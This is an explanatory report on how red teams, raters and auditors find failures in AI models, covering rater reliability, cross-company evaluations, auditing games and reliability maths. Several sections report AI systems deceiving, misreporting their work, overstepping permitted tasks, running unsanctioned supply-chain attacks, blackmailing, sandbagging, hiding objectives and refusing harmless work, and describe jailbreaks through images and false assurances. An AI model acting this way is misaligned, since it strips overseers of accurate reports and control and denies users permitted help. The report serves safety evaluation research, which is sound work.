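Wan and colleagues found, using real outputs, that changing the rater can reverse which of two models looks weaker. They attacked small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 520 harmful requests each and ran eight automated raters on the same 1,040 replies. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 7.7% of the attacks on Llama 3 as successful, against 3.5% for Llama 2. A classifier from HarmBench, a public set of red-teaming tests, counted 1.9% for Llama 3 and 4.4% for Llama 2. The first author's own labels showed hardly any difference (5.0% for Llama 3 and 4.2% for Llama 2). The moderation tool had flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons, and the classifier had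 missed much of the fake news Llama 3 wrote. The classifier's gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels came from one person. The study is therefore better evidence that raters can disagree about which model is weaker than of which rater was right.

### What the attackers thought in 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early study of these questions, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on crowdworkers' own judgement. The 324 workers, all in the United States, made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes, and about 50 of them carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. Each worker held a short conversation with a model, chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. They reported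 success about 35% of the time.

To find out whether other people would agree, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Without the attacker, it rose to 0.55. Attackers may therefore judge their own work somewhat differently from reviewers, though the rise was modest and the reviewers often disagreed with each other too.

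The choice of measure also affected the main finding. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear relation between a model's size and how easy it was to attack. Ganguli and colleagues also scored the replies with a model they had trained on the workers' choices. By that score, among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer, larger ones were harder to attack.

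### How far human raters agree

Agreement in more recent studies ranges from strong to almost none. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) excluded people's ratings of their own prompts and found agreement of about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. But for one of the models tested, disagreement exceeded 20% at the severe end of the scale. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, raters who disagreed usually differed by only one step.

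Raters agree much less on subtle harms. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, found an average kappa of 0.31 on whether a reply was harmful. Raters agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping and least on pity, where kappa was 0.09. A fifth rater settled the disputes, calling 57 of the replies harmful and 86 safe, and these decisions raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%.

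Expertise doesn't necessarily help people agree on what counts as a failure. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models to invented messages about mental health problems, using the same calibrated rubric with eight factors covering safety and quality. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider a minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a red team would most want a clear answer. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. With only three raters, the study can't show how common each view is, but it shows that competent people can apply the same rubric and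 consistently reach different results.

Some disagreement between raters is associated with their identities. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders and found statistically significant differences. Outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised when the content was about Asian people, and more often saw harm where members saw none when it was about women, LGBTQ+ people or Jewish people. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher average harm scores than men.

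A developer can respond by matching raters to the groups that an attack targets, as Google DeepMind's STAR study did in 2024. This probably solves only part of the problem. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) analysed a safety dataset with 123 ratings for each item. The raters agreed little (alpha was 0.24), but their demographics only weakly predicted their answers. Much of the disagreement was between people in the same demographic group.

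### How reliable model raters are

People can't read every reply when a team generates thousands of attacks, so many teams use models as raters. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several such models with the majority vote of human raters on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. When three general chat models flagged a reply, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent safety models gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same attacks on the same targets.

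In other checks, model raters have agreed more closely with people. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that researchers agreed with a model rater 91% of the time on whether a reply fulfilled a dangerous request, in a sample they picked to be difficult. They agreed 79% of the time on whether a model had refused a harmless request. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), the kappa between a model rater and doctoral students who knew the field was 0.72 for one tested model and 0.82 for another, though with only 25 cases each.

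*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches the most pessimistic conclusion about automated raters. It compares four of them with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models and finds that they did only slightly better than chance on average. But people labelled only replies that another automated rater had already flagged as harmful, so the sample contains few of the plain refusals that any rater gets right. The result is a serious warning about borderline cases and unusual attacks, but the raters could still be highly accurate on easier material.

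A rater's errors distort comparisons most when the error rates differ between systems. Let *a* be the true rate of attack success, *t* the share of successful attacks that the rater catches and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then, on average, *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time, and a rater that is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the rater catches 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, the reported rate is 46%. If it catches 90% on the second system and wrongly flags 30%, the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks clearly worse, although the two are equally safe. The same thing can happen when two red teams' attacks produce different styles of reply, even if both teams use the same model as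 a rater.

### How a measure changes the search

Red-teamers learn which results count as successes and look for more of them. This is easiest to see in automated red-teaming, where a program may try thousands of variations on a request and keep the reply that a rater model scores as most harmful. If the rater wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100 and its errors are independent, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that much of the apparent success of one such attack, which can make up to 10,000 tries per request, came from these mistakes. Some other attacks use the rater's verdicts to improve their next prompts, so the program may learn to fool the rater instead of learning to get harmful replies from the model being tested.

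People respond to incentives too. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers for each set of five conversations. Some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, starting with a particular letter, and changing only the group and the letter. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were the most common topics in the sample that reviewers categorized. Among the five most common topics, though, attacks succeeded relatively more often when aimed at non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although the models' training data included Python programs.

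A red-teamer whose finding counts only if a rater agrees has good reason to submit a crude stereotype and leave out a pitying reply to a disabled user. Easily recognised harms are therefore likely to take up too much of a red team's report. The agreement figures in *DisaBench* suggest that choosing such harms would get more findings confirmed. Nobody seems to have measured directly how much this incentive distorts the findings of human teams, and red-teamers can also reuse templates because they are bored or poorly paid. But a developer that ranks its teams by number of confirmed failures should expect them to avoid debatable ones.

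### What shared rubrics gain and cost

Giving every team the same policy and rubric is the natural solution, and there is some evidence that it works. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, a yes-or-no model rater with written criteria agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.81, against 0.76 for one without them. For model raters that used a scale, kappa was 0.71 with criteria and 0.65 without. These gains are small, and the prompts also differed in other ways. Training probably matters as much as the written criteria. The hired raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten examples, and when the researchers checked 90 of the raters' labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether a reply was harmful.

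A rubric helps most when raters disagree because they are confused or careless. It helps much less when they have different views of what a good reply would be, as the psychiatrists did. A developer can force agreement by writing one of those views into the rubric, and may have to for a release decision. Raters will then agree more, but that doesn't show that the developer chose the correct view.

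Rubrics can miss new kinds of failure, because people write them about failures they already know. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers working on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A red-teamer with a checklist of forbidden content might well have dismissed this as a glitch. OpenAI treated it as a risk of fraud and impersonation and built safeguards and tests for it. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity. When their reviewers later sorted the attacks under 20 headings, "Other" was a common choice.

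Teams can avoid much of this drawback if red-teamers search freely and someone else applies the rubric afterwards. OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers to record a risk level and notes on how they chose it, which helps a later reader assess a finding that fits no category. Writing notes takes longer than ticking a box, and someone must still decide whether such findings count as failures.

Using one rubric for every team also brings back shared blind spots, because all the teams will discard whatever the rubric leaves out. A developer can avoid this by letting each team keep its own definition of a failure and sharing only the severity scale, which the developer needs to merge the teams' findings.

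## What does each kind of red team tend to find?

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in detail five operations by Microsoft's combined AI Red Team. They chose these as illustrations, so the cases give an idea of what red teams find when pursuing each objective, but not how often they find it. None of the five concerns misaligned behaviour. The best recent case of that comes from OpenAI.

### Security

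In one operation, the Microsoft team attacked an application that used generative AI to process videos. The team scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing component. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the server send requests to internal systems, and gain access that outsiders shouldn't have. The product's developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

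The AI model had nothing to do with this flaw, and a tester typing prompts would probably never have noticed it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which other researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from the lengths of their tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time. Retraining the model would not have helped, because the leak came from how the services transmitted data.

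Findings like these are easy to hand over to engineers, who can usually repeat the attack, see why it works and rate its severity without much argument. Security teams also find flaws in the model itself, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document, and these are harder to fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that defences can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. They advise developers to assume that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its context.

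### Content policy

In another operation, the team tried to get content that could help with illegal activities from a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but it often complied when the team put the instructions into an image. Although the forbidden subjects weren't new, the team had discovered a gap in the model's safety training that probably applied to many of them. A developer who knows of such a gap can train the model on images in general instead of blocking one subject at a time.

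The attacks these teams find are often simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as methods that use a model's internal calculations to construct an attack, and sometimes better. They cite a study of 100 web pages that had evaded an automated phishing detector, many of them through simple tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo. A content-policy team can therefore find a lot with the same access as a customer.

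Red-teaming in several languages sometimes finds fewer problems than expected. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, although the last stage of their training was in English only. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This is mildly reassuring about English-only tests, such as Google DeepMind's for Gemma 3, but all four languages are widely used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that rarer ones need more study.

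### Unequal treatment and other social harms

The Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. The team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the images by hand. The failure would be a pattern across all the images, even if any single image was unobjectionable, as with the airline's voucher offers in the earlier example.

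Bullwinkel and colleagues show four images from this operation but don't give the tallies, so readers learn more about the method than about the extent of the bias. Fifty images are enough to reveal a strong stereotype, but a slight bias could easily go unnoticed.

A team looking for social harms may also test how a chatbot treats someone in distress. Microsoft's red-teamers held long conversations in which they played a user grieving a loved one, one seeking mental health advice, and one talking of self-harm. A reply can fail without containing anything that a content policy forbids, for example by missing a hint that the user is in danger. At the time of the paper, the team was still writing guidelines for such tests with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts, and the paper gave no results.

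In both operations the user means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to such a user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who tried to get it. The finding is also harder to assess than a security flaw, because the team may not know how likely the reply is to recur or why the model gave it, and other people may not agree that it was harmful.

### Dangerous capabilities

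In Microsoft's example, the team built a scam system to test whether a state-of-the-art language model could persuade people to do risky things. The team got the model to accept the task by telling it that nobody would be harmed, and gave it information about persuasion techniques. They then connected it to speech-to-text and natural-sounding text-to-speech software so that it could talk to a victim without a human scammer.

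A content-policy team could have recorded a jailbreak and stopped as soon as the model complied. The team with the capability objective continued until it had a working demonstration of what a criminal could do with the model and some readily available tools. But the demonstration doesn't show how many people would fall for the scam, or whether the model would be better at it than an ordinary fraudster. To find out, a team would need to run a trial with people, which is slow and raises ethical problems.

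Capability teams depend on specialists more than other teams do. Microsoft found that models used as raters recognise hate speech or sexual content well enough, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it has had to ask experts to assess the risk. A capability team will probably also report fairly often that a model can't do something, which is useful to know before a release.

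### Misaligned behaviour

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on the decision. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

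These failures can occur without anyone attacking the model. The user asks for legitimate work, and the model does more than the user allowed or misreports the result. To notice this, a team has to compare the instructions and the model's own account with a log of what the model did. A content-policy team that read only the final message might miss the failure.

The new model was less prone than the old one to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A red team looking for unfinished work would have recorded an improvement. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The new model's extra persistence may have caused some of the overstepping, though this is a guess, since OpenAI was still planning to investigate what had gone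 wrong.

The public evidence about these tests is thin. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, the Wall Street Journal's report didn't name them. The press accounts don't identify the internal team either. The word "evaluations" suggests that at least some of the evidence came from structured tests rather than open-ended attacks. "Deceptive" could mean anything from a careless summary to deliberate concealment.

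The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, while testing it in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after AISI had told it explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, a cybersecurity test revealed a failure to follow instructions, so the teams' objectives are less separate in practice than they appear.

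### The pattern and its limits

Much of this profile is true by definition, since a security team will report security flaws whatever it comes across. Less obviously, the failures found under each objective also differ in who triggers them and what it takes to confirm them.

| Objective | Typical finding | Who sets it off | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A route to data or privileges, often through ordinary software | An outsider or a hostile user | Repeating the attack |
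| Content policy | A way of asking that gets past refusals | A hostile user | Raters' verdicts on several replies |
| Unequal treatment | A difference across many replies | Ordinary users | Enough replies to rule out chance |
| Other social harms | Poor handling of a vulnerable user | An ordinary user | Specialists' judgement |
| Dangerous capabilities | A demonstration of harmful use, or a failed attempt at one | Someone with a harmful aim | Expert assessment or a realistic trial |
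| Misaligned behaviour | An unauthorised action or a false account of the work | The model, during a legitimate task | A log of the model's actions, set against its instructions |

The table generalises from one or two cases per row, and the companies involved chose which cases to publish. Cases where different teams examined the same model are a better check.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test the same six models

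In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day. Each company also reported results for its own models, so two internal groups with different priorities covered the same six: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Both companies relaxed some of the external safety filters so the tests could run.

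Anthropic mainly wanted to know what harmful things a model might try to do in long, difficult situations. It relied most on an auditing agent, a version of Claude that invents scenarios, simulates the user and the environment, and talks to the model under test for dozens of turns. OpenAI concentrated on whether models follow the right instructions, resist jailbreaks and avoid making up facts. It also tested for scheming, defined here as taking a misaligned action or lying about it, in 13 scenarios it designed with Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group.

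| Subject | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the easiest to jailbreak |
| Deception and scheming | Scenarios too convoluted to give reliable scores | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; almost no difference between the companies |
| Reluctance to answer | o3 refused needlessly most often | The Claude models refused far more often |
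| Flattery and agreement with delusions | A problem in every model except o3 | Not among its tests |
| Whistleblowing | Occasional in every model | Not among its tests |
| Sabotage under the eye of a monitor | Claude models succeeded more often | Not among its tests |
| Conflicting instructions | Not among its tests | Claude models did as well as o3 or slightly better |
| Invented facts | Not among its tests | OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more errors |

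The companies' findings agreed most closely on harmful requests. In Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drugs, weapons or attacks after a direct request or a flimsy excuse, at least when the operator's instructions encouraged them to comply. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguised in about 20 ways, and the same two models complied most. Because the methods were quite different, the same quirk of testing is unlikely to explain both results.

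Each company found more reluctance to answer in the other's models. In Anthropic's extreme scenarios, its rater judged that o3 refused inappropriately about 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Many of these refusals concerned harmless work in fields that sound risky, such as cybersecurity. OpenAI asked factual questions about real people and other subjects without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many completely correct answers, but it also made up more. These results are compatible because a model can be cautious about hacking but willing to answer questions about people, so a developer that had run only one of the tests would have had a skewed view of which models refuse too much.

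A second team helped most clearly on deception. Anthropic's auditing agent often failed to set up the complicated situations it needed, and its rater failed to track the consequences of a model's actions, so Bowman and colleagues didn't publish the scores. OpenAI ran each of its prepared scenarios 100 times and got usable rates. Anthropic had more success with a separate set of carefully built scenarios, in which o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

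### How much the tools mattered

Anthropic also ran a different auditing agent on the same six models. This agent chose its own topics and tried many short exchanges instead of a few long ones. In 50 investigations of each model, it again mainly found prompts that got the models to give harmful help. But o3, which had looked as safe as Anthropic's best models or safer in most of the earlier tests, looked no better than the Claude 4 models in this one. The two agents came from the same company and had similar aims, but the differences in the model that drove them and in their style of conversation were enough to change the result for o3.

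Both companies had designed their tools around their own models. Anthropic's main agent handled tools in a text format that suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of Claude's apparent lead in sabotage to differences in how well the models could work in Anthropic's set-up. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used prompts that human red-teamers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models, and the company gave them to Claude unchanged. Claude did well, but nobody had looked for prompts that would make Claude in particular fail.

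Familiarity doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by attacking its own smaller reasoning models, yet the results were almost the same for both companies.

The raters could also favour one company's style. OpenAI's automated rater at first scored the Claude models below o3 and o4-mini on resisting jailbreaks. Staff read the replies and concluded that rating errors caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained what the law requires, and the rater counted this as a failure. The Claude models gave more replies that steered the user elsewhere instead of refusing bluntly, and the rater had trouble grading these.

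It's hard to tell how many of the failures were new to the company that built the model. OpenAI says Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, and that it had already seen the strength of its reasoning models in internal tests. It names whistleblowing, spiritual language and bizarre behaviour as areas that Anthropic covered and OpenAI did not prioritise. A company has some interest in saying it already knew about its problems, but all six models were in public use when they were tested, so some of the obvious failures had probably already been found. A second team might add more if it tested an unreleased model.

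### Teams that look for the same thing

The Anthropic–OpenAI exercise had no list of known faults to check the results against, so nobody could say what both companies had missed. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking a team that doesn't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a kind of flattery aimed at the system that scores a model's answers during training. They report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

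That experiment included techniques that a customer would be unlikely to think of, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or giving it plain text to continue, without the format of a conversation. A model that has learned to hide something when it speaks as an assistant may reveal it in another role. The experiment also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret.

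This experiment suggests that a developer with only one team might be unlucky. But all four teams had the same task, so the difference between the three that succeeded and the one that failed came from something other than their objective, perhaps skill, methods or access to the model. Marks and colleagues also included no innocent models, so the teams could not wrongly accuse one.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added that risk. Their subject was sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One group of researchers, the builders, prepared five models. Two of them, named Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests than they could have, and three were innocent, though two of the innocent ones had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A single team of auditors had to work out which were which. (The paper calls the builders the red team and the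 auditors the blue team, although the auditors did the work that this report calls red-teaming.)

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught Oak, accused all three innocent models, and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to release. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer made Cedar's scores jump, which exposed it. This time they classified two models correctly, Cedar and one of the innocent ones.

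They also changed their minds about Oak and cleared it. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks that involved tools, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on one. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to convict it. So the same people, with the same objective and a better method, caught a different one of the two guilty models in each phase. They would have caught both if they had accused every model that looked suspicious in either phase, but that would have meant accusing all five.

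Taylor and colleagues say that having one team of auditors made it difficult to judge each method independently. The team chose what to try, how long to persist and which evidence to trust. For instance, the measurements of internal activity pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them. A second team might have acted on them. The same auditors couldn't play again with another method because they would already have known the answers, so Taylor and colleagues could only examine the methods afterwards, when the answers were known.

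### Holding the auditor constant

An automated auditor can start each investigation with no memory of earlier ones, which makes cleaner comparisons possible. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. The same agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

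With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that plays out prepared scenarios, and the success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But the extra material changed what the agent found:

| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive deference to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
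| A concern with animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Across these two behaviours, the agent succeeded in 78 of 128 runs with the transcripts and 77 of 128 without them, so a total would hide the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these examples because the contrast is large, and it may be much smaller for most of the 14 behaviours. They think Petri helps with behaviours that emerge over several turns of conversation, but note that its standard scenarios cover a fairly narrow range, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage. These scenarios work rather like an objective, because they determine which situations the auditor explores.

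Other tools made a bigger difference to the overall rate. The agent did best, at 58.0%, when a helper model wrote varied texts for the target to continue. When the agent wrote these texts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. A tool meant to make the target more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. An extra tool therefore doesn't guarantee more findings, and the same may be true of human teams that receive another team's transcripts and don't know how to interpret them.

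*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varies what the auditor knows. Its automated auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, investigate DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 with different kinds of background material or none. The analysis treats each pairing of auditor and target separately because both shape the conversation. According to the subtitle, the auditor's results "can be sensitive" to the context it receives. Changing that context is also close to changing the objective, since a red team's brief is part of its context.

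### Objective, skill, access, tools and time

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the objective. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, they had different objectives, but also different staff, tools and raters, and each knew its own models best. Anthropic's two agents disagreed about o3, which suggests that the tools alone could account for some of the differences between the companies' results. The four teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment shared an objective and differed in other ways. Taylor and colleagues' auditors kept the same members and objective from one phase to the next, but gained both a new kind of access and more time.

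The comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues comes closest, because the same agent did all the work within the same limits. But the agent had ten guesses at a planted behaviour, whereas a human team has to decide for itself whether there is anything to find. Microsoft's five cases come from real products and a single team, but each objective was tested on a different product, so they don't show what testers looking for gender bias would have noticed in the video application.

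A developer could run a fairer test with three teams of similar skill, assigned at random and given the same model, access and hours. Two teams would have the same objective and the third a different one. The developer could then compare the number of distinct failures found by the two matching teams combined with the number found by one of them and the third team combined. It would have to count anything that is a failure under any team's criteria, or the third team's findings might be left out.

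## When does a different team find more than a second round by the same team?

A second team finds more than the first team would in another round if it is more likely to find the failures the first team missed. It doesn't have to be better overall, and having a different goal doesn't guarantee that it will find more. The mathematics comes from software engineering, where researchers first asked whether people who work separately make different mistakes.

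### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran every version on the same million random inputs. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

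About half of the faults (defects in the code) involved two or more versions. For instance, more than one programmer checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every fault shared by multiple versions involved versions from both universities, so shared lecturers don't explain the pattern.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation of why independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an unknown input, that input is probably a hard one, and a second program is more likely to fail on it too. In an invented example with five inputs, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If their failures were independent, two such programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time,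 but they both fail 0.37% of the time, about a hundred times as often.

AI systems that write code show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents built on many different models and tested the 48 programs that passed a first screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115, and many had made the same geometrical mistake in different programming languages. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of wrong answers from 387 to 131. But a single very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, so much of the benefit probably came from outvoting it.

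*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also compared mixed groups of models with repeated use of one model. Overall, voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model had written all three, the figure fell below 30%. Using a different model therefore helped more than using the same one again, but the programs' failures were still far from independent. These results are about writing code, so they are only indirect evidence about models that write attacks.

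### The probability that both rounds miss

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same reasoning to people who look for faults in one finished program. The algebra applies equally well to red teams that look for failures in an AI model.

For each possible failure *i*, let *a*(*i*) be team A's miss probability, the chance that one round by the team fails to find it, and let *b*(*i*) be the same for team B. E[*a*] is the average of *a*(*i*) over all failures, weighted by how likely each is to be present. This is the chance that A misses a failure chosen at random with those weights.

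Start with a single failure. If the teams don't influence each other, the chance that both miss it is *a*(*i*) × *b*(*i*). The chance that both miss a random failure is the average of these products, E[*ab*]. The covariance of *a* and *b* is the difference between this average and the product of the two separate averages, E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*]. Rearranging gives:

P(A and B both miss) = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

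For two rounds by team A, put *a* in place of *b*. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so:

P(A misses twice) = E[*a*]² + Var(*a*)

The first term on each right-hand side is the value under statistical independence. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if A finds every failure equally hard to find. Repetition therefore does worse than independence for any realistic team, because the first round removes mostly the failures that A finds easily and leaves a set that is harder on average for the second.

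The covariance is negative when failures that are hard for team A to find tend to be easy for team B. Together, the two teams then miss fewer failures than they would if their misses were independent.

### A content team and a security team

Suppose a model has five content failures and five security failures. Team A looks for forbidden content, and it misses each content failure with probability 0.2 and each security failure with probability 0.9. Team B looks for security flaws, and it misses each content failure with probability 0.9 and each security failure with probability 0.2.

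| Testing | Chance of missing a random failure | Average number found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One round by either team | (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55 | 4.5 |
| Two rounds by A | (0.2² + 0.9²) / 2 = 0.425 | 5.75 |
| Two rounds, under statistical independence | 0.55² = 0.3025 | 6.98 |
| One round by A and one by B | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 8.2 |

The variance here is 0.1225 and the covariance is −0.1225, so two rounds by the same team find fewer failures than two independent rounds would, and one round by each team finds more by the same amount. About 82% of the failures A misses in its first round are security failures. A second round by A would miss 77% of everything A missed the first time, while a round by B would miss only 33%. A third round would bring A's total to 6.3, and A would need ten rounds in total to overtake one round by each team.

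Suppose the model also has five failures of a kind that neither team is looking for, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, and each team misses each of these with probability 0.95. After one round each, the teams leave on average 1.8 of the original ten failures and 4.5 of the new five undetected. About 71% of the undetected failures are then of the kind neither team targeted, and coverage has dropped from 82% to 58%.

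Another round by both teams would find about 1.9 more failures and raise the untargeted share of the failures still unfound to 93%. A round by a third team that missed a fifth of the untargeted failures would find 3.6 of them, but to set up that team, the developer would first have to realise that this kind of failure exists.

### When the same team should go again

Opposite strengths don't always justify bringing in a second team. Suppose two kinds of failure are equally common, and team A misses 30% of the first kind and 40% of the second, while team B misses 90% and 60%. The covariance of their miss rates is negative, because A is better at finding the first kind than the second, and B is the reverse. Yet two rounds by A leave (0.3² + 0.4²) / 2, or 12.5%, of failures undetected, while one round by each team leaves (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 2, or 25.5%. A second round by A finds more because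 A is better than B at finding both kinds.

A round by B finds more than a second round by A exactly when E[*ab*] is smaller than E[*a*²]. In the last example, B would miss 73% of what A had missed, while A would miss only 36% of it on a second round. To choose between the two, a developer needs to know how much B would find of what A missed, which it can estimate from the measured overlap between rounds. B's overall success rate isn't enough to decide this, and neither is the sign of the covariance.

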